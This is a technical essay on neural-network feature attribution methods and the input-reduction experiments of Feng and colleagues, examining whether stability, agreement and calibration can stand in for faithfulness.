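# Pathologies of neural model interpretations, and whether stability and agreement metrics can be trusted

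## What feature attributions claim and how they are computed

A feature attribution is a set of scores meant to measure how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. These parts, called features, may be the words of a sentence, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. Researchers usually compute attributions for neural networks, because nobody can directly read the reason for a network's prediction from the very large number of small arithmetic steps that produce it. People mostly see attributions displayed as heatmaps, in which a stronger colour over a word or an image region marks a higher score.

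Attributions can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy does not. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but the attribution for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data.

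That diagnosis holds only if the attribution is right, and Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave reason to doubt this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input, which they call input reduction, and found that neural models often keep a confident prediction on fragments that mean nothing to people. They also saw heatmaps shift drastically while the prediction stayed the same. Since there is rarely a known correct explanation to compare against, researchers often judge an attribution by whether it holds steady or whether other methods match it. The value of either check depends first on what an attribution is supposed to be right about.

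### The methods, applied to a two-word phrase

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution for a network that computes a function F of n input features. For an input x, the attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of feature i to F(x) relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The paper's definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and attribution methods define it differently.

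A model small enough to work through by hand shows the differences. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives a phrase the score f = 2g + vg, where g is 1 if the phrase contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and v is defined the same way for "very". The word "very" raises the score only when "good" is also present. The phrase "very good" scores 3, "good" scores 2, and both "very" and the empty phrase score 0.

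Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes one feature, runs the model again and records how much the output falls. Removing "good" lowers the score from 3 to 0, and removing "very" lowers it from 3 to 2, so their attributions are 3 and 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) does the same for images by covering one part of the picture at a time. Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the model for every feature.

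The gradient takes less computation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear model, where the size of each pixel's weight gives that pixel's importance, and then treated a deep network as roughly linear near one image. The weights of this linear approximation are the gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, or how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes every slope. For "very good", the slope with respect to g is 2 + v = 3, and the slope with respect to v is g = 1.

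Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which is 1 for both words here, so the results are again 3 and 1. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give this argument for the method in *SmoothGrad*, but also note the drawback that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map. Networks that process language represent each word as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, so the method takes the dot product of the embedding and its gradient. Feng and colleagues used this as a fast approximation to leave-one-out, and report that it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search.

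Slopes mislead where a function has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues offer the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the slope is zero, and the gradient assigns no importance to the only feature there is. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

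aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. On the line from the empty phrase to "very good", g and v both equal α. The slope for "good" is 2 + α, which averages 2.5, and the slope for "very" is α, which averages 0.5.

Smilkov and colleagues found that the slope for a single pixel can also vary widely between images that people can't tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with random noise added. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, so it describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. For the two-word phrase, SmoothGrad returns the same 3 and 1 as the plain gradient, because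 the slopes there rise linearly and the noise cancels out on average.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It switches random subsets of the features off, records the model's output for each altered input, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Because the altered inputs are a random sample, a second run may give somewhat different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The coefficients also depend on the weighting. If all four versions of the phrase count equally, a linear regression with an intercept gives coefficients of 2.5 and 0.5. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the same regression gives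 about 2.67 and 0.67, and steeper weighting brings the coefficients closer to 3 and 1.

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, one reveals the features to the model one at a time and notes how much each new feature changes the expected output. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. With M features this amounts to

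φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which averages 2.5. "Very" adds 0 or 1, which averages 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among attributions that treat the output as a sum of feature effects, only this formula satisfies three conditions. The scores plus a fixed base value must equal the model's output. Absent features must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. One can replace absent features with reference values or average over the values they usually take given the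 features still present, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent. Exact computation becomes impractical beyond a couple of dozen features, so software usually approximates the scores.

Attention weights are part of the model's own computation, unlike the other attributions, which are computed to explain it. Many language models use these weights to build a representation of a text by taking weighted averages over its words. The objection to reading them as importance scores, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, is that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the prediction does not determine the weights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue more generally that a mechanism that looks interpretable by design still needs testing like any other explanation.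 The comparison below omits attention because the film-review score has no attention layer.

| Method | What the number measures | "good" | "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | fall in the score when the word goes | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | slope at the full phrase, times the word's value | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | slope averaged on the way up from the empty phrase | 2.5 | 0.5 |
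| Shapley values | average gain from adding the word, over both orders | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Every number in the table is correct, but the methods differ in how they assign the term vg, which adds 1 to the score only when both words are present. Leave-one-out assigns the full 1 to each word, because deleting either word removes it, so its scores add up to 4 although the phrase scores only 3. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign half to each word. The leave-one-out score of 1 for "very" is the one to use for predicting what happens when that word is deleted. Dividing the phrase's 3 points exactly between the words requires a split such as 2.5 for "good" and 0.5 for "very".

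A heatmap gives each word a single number, so it cannot show the combined effect of two words. Jacovi and Goldberg list independent contributions as one of the assumptions behind heatmaps, but they decline to endorse it.

Even a single method can give more than one correct attribution for the same input, depending on the baseline. With the one-word phrase "good" as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to "good" and 1 to "very", since only "very" differs between the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar product of two features and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also don't match in general. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with zero as the baseline, Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues,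 who introduced Integrated Gradients, concede that the choice between these results is somewhat subjective.

### Confidence and calibration

An attribution often divides up the model's confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label. Feng and colleagues define a word's leave-one-out importance as the model's confidence in the original label with the word present, minus its confidence in that label with the word removed. Simonyan and colleagues preferred to use the raw class score for their visualisations, because lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability.

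A model's confidence score applies only to its prediction. If the model is 95% confident in a prediction, the heatmap explaining it is not necessarily 95% likely to be correct, and none of the methods above estimates that likelihood.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Feng and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks are overconfident, and that pure noise can sometimes trigger a highly confident classification. Poor calibration is a defect of the model, and an attribution may still describe that model accurately. If confidence stays high after someone deletes a word that any human reader would need, leave-one-out will give the word a low score, which correctly describes the model's behavior. Good calibration does not show that a heatmap is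 accurate either, since it measures how often predictions are correct, not which features produced them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model should be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that much of the literature confuses the two, and they use criminal sentencing to show the danger. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but false, it may be worse than no explanation.

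An explanation can also help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

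An attribution can also be faithful without being plausible. The attribution to "Posting" was valuable to Ribeiro and colleagues because the word is an absurd reason to call a text atheist. A method tuned to please human readers would tend to hide such findings.

Faithfulness is probably best treated as a matter of degree. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model, and they aim for one that fits the model's behaviour near a single input. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, and want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

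### Why researchers turned to stability and agreement

Measuring faithfulness directly would take a correct explanation to compare against, and there usually isn't one. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. For the same reason, annotators can't provide reliable labels. They can say which words or pixels ought to matter, but a model may rely on something else. Sundararajan and colleagues mention an image of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also picked out pixels on the leaf. A comparison with a box drawn around the insect would count those pixels as errors, though the network may well have used them.

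Smilkov and colleagues also had no ground truth, so they looked at a random sample of 200 images and judged by eye whether the highlights fell on the object. By that standard, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient, which is evidence of plausibility. They acknowledged that a speckled map might still be faithful to a network that really does use scattered pixels.

A more direct test is to delete the features with the highest scores and see whether the output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that an image with pixels removed may be unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output could fall for that reason alone. No empirical test they could think of could separate errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method. Even full knowledge of the model would not be enough, as the phrase "very good" shows, because someone also has to decide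 what the scores should measure.

Researchers usually don't know the correct explanation unless a test is designed to include one, so they adopted two common substitutes for checking correctness. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, random seed or trained model changes slightly. Agreement is how similar the explanations from different methods are for the same prediction of the same model. Both require only computing explanations and comparing them.

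Jacovi and Goldberg trace the case for stability to the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, a method that gives different explanations for nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs must be unfaithful. They add that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would have to cover a huge number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Agreement between methods is appealing for a different reason, which is that independent witnesses are unlikely to invent the same false story, but the methods may not be independent. On "very good", leave-one-out agrees perfectly with gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients agrees perfectly with Shapley values, but the two pairs contradict each other even though all four methods are correct.

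## Input reduction and the experiments of Feng and colleagues

If leave-one-out identifies the words that a prediction depends on, deleting the low-scoring words should leave the important ones. Feng and colleagues tested this with input reduction and found that people mostly couldn't make sense of the words that remained.

### The algorithm

For an input x made up of the words x₁ to xₙ, let y be the label the model predicts and f(y | x) its confidence in that label. The importance of the word xᵢ is

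g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where x₋ᵢ is the input without xᵢ. A positive score means that confidence falls when the word goes, and a negative score means that it rises. Feng and colleagues approximated these scores with gradient times input. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and record the predicted label y.
2. Score every remaining word.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model again.
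4. If the prediction is still y, return to step 2 with the shorter input. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

Input reduction does not use the correct answer, because y is whatever the model predicted. The stopping rule sets no lower limit on confidence, so a fragment may keep its label while the model becomes much less sure of it. However, the choice of which word to remove does push confidence upwards, because the lowest-scoring word is the one whose removal leaves confidence highest. If its score is negative, deleting it makes the model more confident.

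Always deleting the single lowest-scoring word can miss shorter fragments, so Feng and colleagues added a beam search. It follows several partly reduced versions of the input at once and allows any of the k lowest-scoring words to be removed next, where k is max(1, min(5, L − 3)) and L is the current number of words. The search considers five words while the input has eight or more, three when it has six, and one when it has four or fewer. Larger beams gave comparable results. Because the search was meant to find the shortest fragments possible, the average lengths below show what a deliberate search can reach.

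### The question about the Broncos

The lines below show one reduction in full. The model reads a passage about the Super Bowl and marks the words that answer a question. The passage states that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model assigns one probability to where the answer starts and another to where it ends, then selects the span with the highest product of the two. It selects "Stanford University" at every line.

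| Question | Start | End | Product | Word deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | the |
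| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |

After the first deletion, a human reader can no longer answer the question, because the passage names two teams and the question now names neither, but the model's confidence rises slightly. Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as high throughout the reduction, which is true until the last line, where deleting "Where" cuts the product from 0.84 to 0.20. The stopping rule allows this deletion because the label does not change.

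A leave-one-out heatmap of the full question would not highlight "Broncos". Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the method, since the heatmap correctly shows that removing the word hardly changes the model's output. A reader who knows that "Broncos" is essential to the question can spot the problem from the heatmap.

Leave-one-out can't expose every problem of this kind, because it only tries inputs that are one word shorter than the original. Suppose a model has 90% confidence on a three-word input A B C, and a person would need A to answer. Deleting A lowers the confidence to 30%, deleting B lowers it to 60%, and deleting C changes nothing. The heatmap highlights A and looks reasonable. But if C is deleted first, deleting A as well might leave the confidence at 90%, with only B remaining. Feng and colleagues recommend input reduction as a stress test for cases like this,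 where unreasonable behaviour appears only after several harmless-looking deletions.

### How short the inputs became

The experiments covered three tasks, using a published model and the validation examples for each. DrQA was the model for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of passages and questions like the one about the Broncos. BiMPM was the model for SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer was the model for VQA, a dataset of questions about images. All three models process text word by word with recurrent networks, and all predate large pretrained language models such as BERT.

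Feng and colleagues shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA and only the hypothesis in SNLI. The average SQuAD question shrank from 11.5 words to 2.27, the average SNLI hypothesis from 7.5 to 1.50, and the average VQA question from 6.2 to 2.30. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. They reported similar results on two single-input tasks, sentiment analysis and quiz questions.

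Some of the fragments are absurd. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" became "Where". Others are easier to defend. With the premise "a man in a black shirt is playing a guitar", the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" shrank to "blue", and the model still predicted a contradiction, which many people would also guess.

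The model also sees more than the one-word fragment, since the passage, premise or image stays whole. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, found that 40% of their SQuAD reductions removed the entire question. In those cases the model picked the same answer from the passage alone, so the reduction does not show which words of the question mattered.

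The models are as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals because the procedure accepts only reductions that leave the prediction unchanged. The findings about the models are how much of the input could be deleted and how little confidence the models usually lost.

### What people could do with the fragments

To test whether the fragments still justified the predictions, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. Separately, workers saw each original next to two shortened versions of the same length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting random words, and chose which of the two they preferred.

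| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on reduced inputs | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The other accuracies are percentages.

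Accuracy more than halved on SQuAD and on SNLI entailment, but it hardly moved on SNLI neutral. One likely reason is that the neutral examples were already hard before reduction, so accuracy had less room to fall. "Neutral" is also a natural answer to a fragment that contains too little to decide anything, so a worker who was guessing could easily get these examples right.

Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the reduced inputs lack the information to support any label is too strong for SNLI. If a worker ignored the text and guessed, their accuracies on the three classes would add up to about 100%, however much they favoured one label. The three accuracies add up to 141% on the reduced hypotheses and 208% on the originals, so people lost a good deal of information, but not all of it. Workers' preferences between reduced inputs and random words are also less uniform than the "almost fifty-fifty"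 that Feng and colleagues report. Workers chose the reduced inputs in 61.60% of cases on VQA, but leaned towards the random words on SNLI entailment.

Longpre and colleagues measured how well people can answer from reduced questions, which a preference between two fragments doesn't show. They used 100 SQuAD examples and the later models BERT and XLNet. People scored an F1 of 91.2 on the full questions, 41.6 on BERT's fragments, 37.6 on XLNet's and 26.5 on questions shortened at random. Input reduction therefore preserved somewhat more of what people need than random deletion did, but far less than the full question contains.

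Longpre and colleagues conclude that the fragments from BERT and XLNet are no easier to interpret than those from DrQA, but they list the earlier human score of 31.7 on DrQA's fragments as exact match, which counts only perfect answers. It is an F1 score and should be compared with the 41.6 for BERT. The conclusion still roughly holds, because their workers also did better on the full questions than the earlier workers did. People kept 39% of their original score on DrQA's fragments, 46% on BERT's and 41% on XLNet's.

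### How far the result extends

Reduced inputs often lead a different model to the same prediction. Feng and colleagues took fifty SNLI inputs from each class that had been reduced using BiMPM and gave them to a model with a different architecture, the Decomposable Attention Model. It made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This is well above the one-third agreement expected from random guessing among three labels, but Feng and colleagues give no figure for hypotheses shortened at random. Some of the agreement may come from the premises, which both models read in full.

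Longpre and colleagues made such a comparison for question answering by giving BERT models fragments that a model trained on a different dataset had produced. On average, these fragments closed 46.6% of the gap between the models' F1 on randomly shortened questions and their F1 on the full ones. Different models also tend to keep some of the same words. Fragments from models of the same kind trained with different random seeds overlapped by 57.1%, against 13.8% for random deletion, and fragments from DrQA and BERT overlapped by 32.1%. Across six question-answering datasets, the average length of the reduced questions ranged from 1.05 to 2.65 words, so pretraining on large amounts of text had not removed the effect. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident on the fragment than on the full question in 85% of cases.

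Input reduction also works on models that output something other than a label. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) applied a version of the method to a network that turns school arithmetic problems into equations. For half of the problems the network could solve, the method could remove more than about two thirds of the words before the equation became wrong. The network still solved one problem, with 99% confidence, when it was reduced to "his number0 each his number1 many", where "number0" and "number1" stand for quantities.

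For large language models, the closest evidence concerns prompts. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used delta debugging, a technique programmers use to shrink an input while it still triggers a bug. They applied it to the worked example in a prompt that shows a model how to translate programming requests into logical expressions. Six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters still produced the same expressions after an average of 65.3% of the example's characters were removed. The identifiers and logical expressions mattered more than the prose. This shows that much of the example was redundant, which is a weaker finding than showing that a model gives the same answer without the question. Alfageeh and colleagues also did not test whether people could follow what remained.

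In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) instead deleted words by a fixed rule. They filtered questions by part of speech, at one level keeping only nouns, verbs and numbers, and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell as the filter became stricter, whereas input reduction preserves the model's prediction. The results are compatible because input reduction searches for a fragment that keeps the prediction on one particular input. An eleven-word question has 2,048 possible subsets of words, and the search needs to find only one short subset that keeps the prediction, even if most of the others would change it. Input reduction therefore doesn't show that a model ignores most of the words it reads.

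Results also depend on the software. AllenNLP's *input reduction* uses a beam of three by default, while Feng and colleagues used five. TextAttack, a library for testing language models, ranks words by deleting them instead of by gradient. Its version does not remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the", so it could not have followed the Broncos path, which removes "the" twice. Anyone comparing fragments from either tool with the published lengths needs to note these settings.

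### Whether the reduced input is an explanation

Feng and colleagues think their fragments are more like adversarial examples (inputs altered to expose a model's weaknesses) than explanations. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) also classifies input reduction as an adversarial attack, but uses it to explain predictions as well. In its example, a model labels the names in a sentence as people, organisations or places, and input reduction showed that the words "in downtown" were enough to produce the label "location". That looks like a rule a person could state and check, whereas the same procedure reduced the question about Tesla to the word "did".

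Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) make the case for calling such a fragment an explanation in *What made you do this?*. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set S of features for which f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S keeps the features in S and masks the rest, and τ is a confidence threshold that the user chooses. Such a subset identifies information that is enough for the decision, but doesn't summarise the model's computation. Anyone can verify that the subset is sufficient by running the model on x_S.

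Carter and colleagues mask features until none remain, then take the smallest set of remaining features along the way that meets the confidence threshold, because confidence can drop below the threshold and recover as more features disappear. Input reduction stops at the first change of label and can miss a shorter fragment further on. Carter and colleagues also mask the subset they have found and look for another among the remaining features. In one beer review they found three subsets with no words in common, each enough for the model to predict a positive aroma rating. A single fragment may thus be one of several that could each support the prediction, and presenting it as the reason would be misleading. If the model reaches the decision even on an average, uninformative input, their method returns no subset. The SQuAD questions that shrank to nothing are a similar case.

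How much a fragment explains also depends on what "sufficient" means. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) distinguishes keeping the same answer from keeping nearly the same probabilities for all answers. The last fragment of the Broncos question keeps the same answer, so it passes the weaker test, but it seems to fail the stricter one because the product falls from 0.80 to 0.20.

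*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) uses an even stricter definition, in which a set of features is sufficient only if every input that shares those features receives the same decision. Input reduction only deletes words and never tries replacing them with others. "Where did the Panthers practice for the Super Bowl?" contains every word of "Where did practice Super?", but its correct answer is San Jose State's facility, not Stanford. If DrQA answers that question correctly, the fragment is not sufficient by this definition, and the model does use the team's name when the question includes it. Feng and colleagues don't report this test. A correct answer would also qualify their verdict on the model, because a model that answers Stanford when no team is named has a different fault from one that never uses the team's name.

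Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, raise a different doubt. They study a common metric, also named sufficiency, that subtracts the model's confidence on the selected features from its confidence on the full input. Lower is better. For "did" this gives 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, a better score than the full question's 0. But people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its training data, and the model never learned how to handle the one-word question "did". Its response may depend on the random seed or on its designers' choices. Hase and colleagues accept that the response is still a fact about that one trained model. The 57.1% overlap between seeds that Longpre and colleagues measured suggests that chance accounts for part of a fragment's wording, but not most of it.

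*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used input reduction to interpret a sentiment classifier, and accepted the method provided that the model's confidence is meaningful on inputs it has not seen before. The ranking of the words also has to be trustworthy. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) altered models so that their gradients gave misleading importance scores. Input reduction then left mostly stop words, wrongly implying that they were the most important. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them would avoid this particular attack, because it uses no gradients.

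A reduced input is a limited explanation, if it is one at all. "Where did practice Super?" shows that these words are enough for this model, given this passage, to answer "Stanford University" with high confidence. This explanation is faithful but implausible, like the weight on "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, and it is useful to someone looking for faults in the model. It doesn't establish that these words produced the answer to the full question, because other fragments might have preserved that answer equally well.

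Rejecting the fragment as an explanation also casts doubt on leave-one-out. Input reduction with exact scores is leave-one-out repeated, so anyone who distrusts the model's confidence on "Where did practice Super?" has to say at which deletion it stopped being trustworthy. Deleting a single word can already produce a question nobody would ask. Leave-one-out computes the score of "Broncos" from the model's response to "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", though one can argue that this is close enough to normal text and the four-word remnant is not. Whether the response is a defect of the model or a reasonable guess from the remaining words depends on why the confidence stays high.

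## Why a meaningless fragment can keep the prediction

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a model can stay confident after input reduction. The model may be overconfident on any input unlike its training data. It may have learned an accidental cue, such as a word that happens to go with one label in one dataset. Or the fragment may contain real evidence for the answer that people fail to recognise. Each explanation calls for a different response. An overconfident model needs better uncertainty estimates, a dataset with accidental cues needs repair, and a model that uses real evidence may need no correction. Different fragments may have different causes.

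### Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs

Feng and colleagues favour overconfidence as the explanation for why a model keeps its prediction on a meaningless fragment. Standard training, known as maximum likelihood, raises the probability that a model assigns to the correct label of each training example. Because every training example has a correct label, this training does not teach the model to spread its probability evenly when an input supports no label. Image researchers had already described "rubbish examples", which a person would place in no class but a network classifies with high confidence. Feng and colleagues argue that input reduction turns a valid input into a rubbish example, sometimes in one step, as with the Broncos question.

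A narrower version of this explanation is that the model overfits. Late in training, a network can keep improving its training score by making its probabilities more extreme, without becoming more accurate on new data. If overfitting were the cause, input reduction should work less well on a model from early in training. Feng and colleagues tested this on copies of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data, and the early copies gave similar results. They conclude that the training objective has to change.

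Feng and colleagues also doubt that temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence, would help. It divides all of a model's raw scores by one positive number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. They object that this corrects the confidence scores as a whole and not the score of any particular fragment. A simpler objection is that the division leaves the highest score highest, so each fragment keeps its label, and the stopping rule checks only the label.

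### Training a model to be unsure about fragments

Their own remedy adds the missing lesson to the training. They reduced every training example, collected all the shortest fragments that the beam search found, and fine-tuned the existing model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum is the usual likelihood, taken over normal examples x with their labels y. The second sum is taken over the reduced examples x̃. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible labels, which is largest when the model gives every label the same probability. For the three SNLI labels, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11, and three equal probabilities have an entropy of about 1.10. The constant λ, which weights the second sum, was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of normal examples and two batches of reduced examples.

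| Task | Model accuracy | Words left after reduction | Human score on reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 46.97 → 48.92 (mean of the three classes) |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 |

The question about Tesla had earlier shrunk to "did", with a model confidence of 0.91. Now it shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. Feng and colleagues report that human accuracy rose on all three tasks, but the gain on SNLI was about two points, and the score for the neutral class fell from 52.66 to 50.50.

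Some of the improvement on SQuAD may come from length, since readers can learn more from five words than from two. But the surviving words were also better chosen. When crowd workers again compared the reduced questions with random fragments of the same length, their preference for the reduced questions rose from 53.70% to 62.75%. On VQA, that preference barely changed, from 61.60% to 61.88%.

Training a model to be unsure about a fragment will make it less sure, whatever had made it confident before, so the success of the remedy does not confirm the diagnosis. In a more informative control experiment, Feng and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths, and this improved neither the model's accuracy nor the length of its reduced inputs. Random fragments, like those the search finds, are unlike normal questions, so if the model were overconfident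 on broken text in general, training on them should have helped at least a little. The problem seems to lie with the particular fragments that the search finds.

### Whether better-calibrated models resist reduction

Longpre and colleagues tested the overconfidence explanation with pretrained models, which earlier studies had found to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data, with calibration errors up to 3.5 times lower than those of older models. If poor calibration were responsible, the shortening of questions should stop sooner for BERT and XLNet. But their SQuAD fragments were only slightly longer than DrQA's, averaging 2.32 and 2.65 words against 2.04, and BERT was usually more confident on the fragment than on the full question. Longpre and colleagues conclude that poor calibration does not explain the effect.

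That conclusion goes too far, because calibration is averaged over many inputs, while input reduction searches for fragments that keep the model's confidence high. A model can be well calibrated on a typical sample of unfamiliar text and still be overconfident on the few fragments this search selects. BERT's extra confidence on its fragments comes partly from that selection.

BERT's results on random fragments support this reading. Its F1 score was 87.7 on full SQuAD questions but 26.4 on questions shortened at random to the same lengths as the fragments chosen to keep its confidence high. BERT usually can't recover the answer from two or three random words of a question, and people score almost the same as BERT on these randomly shortened questions. BERT's confidence on the random fragments, where it is mostly wrong, would be a fairer test of calibration than its confidence on the chosen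 ones.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the fragments keep the prediction, because the fragments overlap heavily between models trained with different random seeds. Two such models reached exactly the same fragment 33.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random deletion. The cause therefore lies largely in the data and the training method. It could still be overconfidence, because models trained in the same way on the same data could be overconfident on the same inputs.

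### The evidence in the passage

The 40% of SQuAD reductions that removed the entire question suggest that the model got the answer from the passage. Longpre and colleagues had a good reason for leaving the passage whole. The answer has to be a stretch of the passage, so deleting words from the passage changes which answers are available, and deleting everything except the answer would leave the model no other choice.

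The model's confidence in this task is also only the probability of one span relative to the other spans in the passage. Every question in the datasets that Longpre and colleagues used can be answered from its passage, so the models had no training examples where the right choice was no span. When DrQA gives "Colorado Springs experiments" a probability of 0.91 for the question "did", it has only ranked that phrase far above the others in a two-sentence passage. A model can learn which phrases are more likely to be asked about, so choosing one of them when the question is missing is a sensible guess, though 0.91 is probably too high a probability for it.

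Question words can narrow the guess further. If a passage contains a single date, "when" is enough to find the answer. The most common words in the non-empty fragments were "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when". Longpre and colleagues caution that these words are also among the most frequent in SQuAD questions, so their presence in the fragments is hard to interpret. Still, the Broncos question fits the idea, because the model's confidence collapsed only when "Where" was removed.

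The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with BERT's score of 26.4 on random fragments. An empty question is the same whether its words were removed by a search or at random, so the model would give its original answer in both cases. If 40% of the questions were empty and of average difficulty, they alone would bring the random score to about 35. Longpre and colleagues may have left empty questions out of that comparison.

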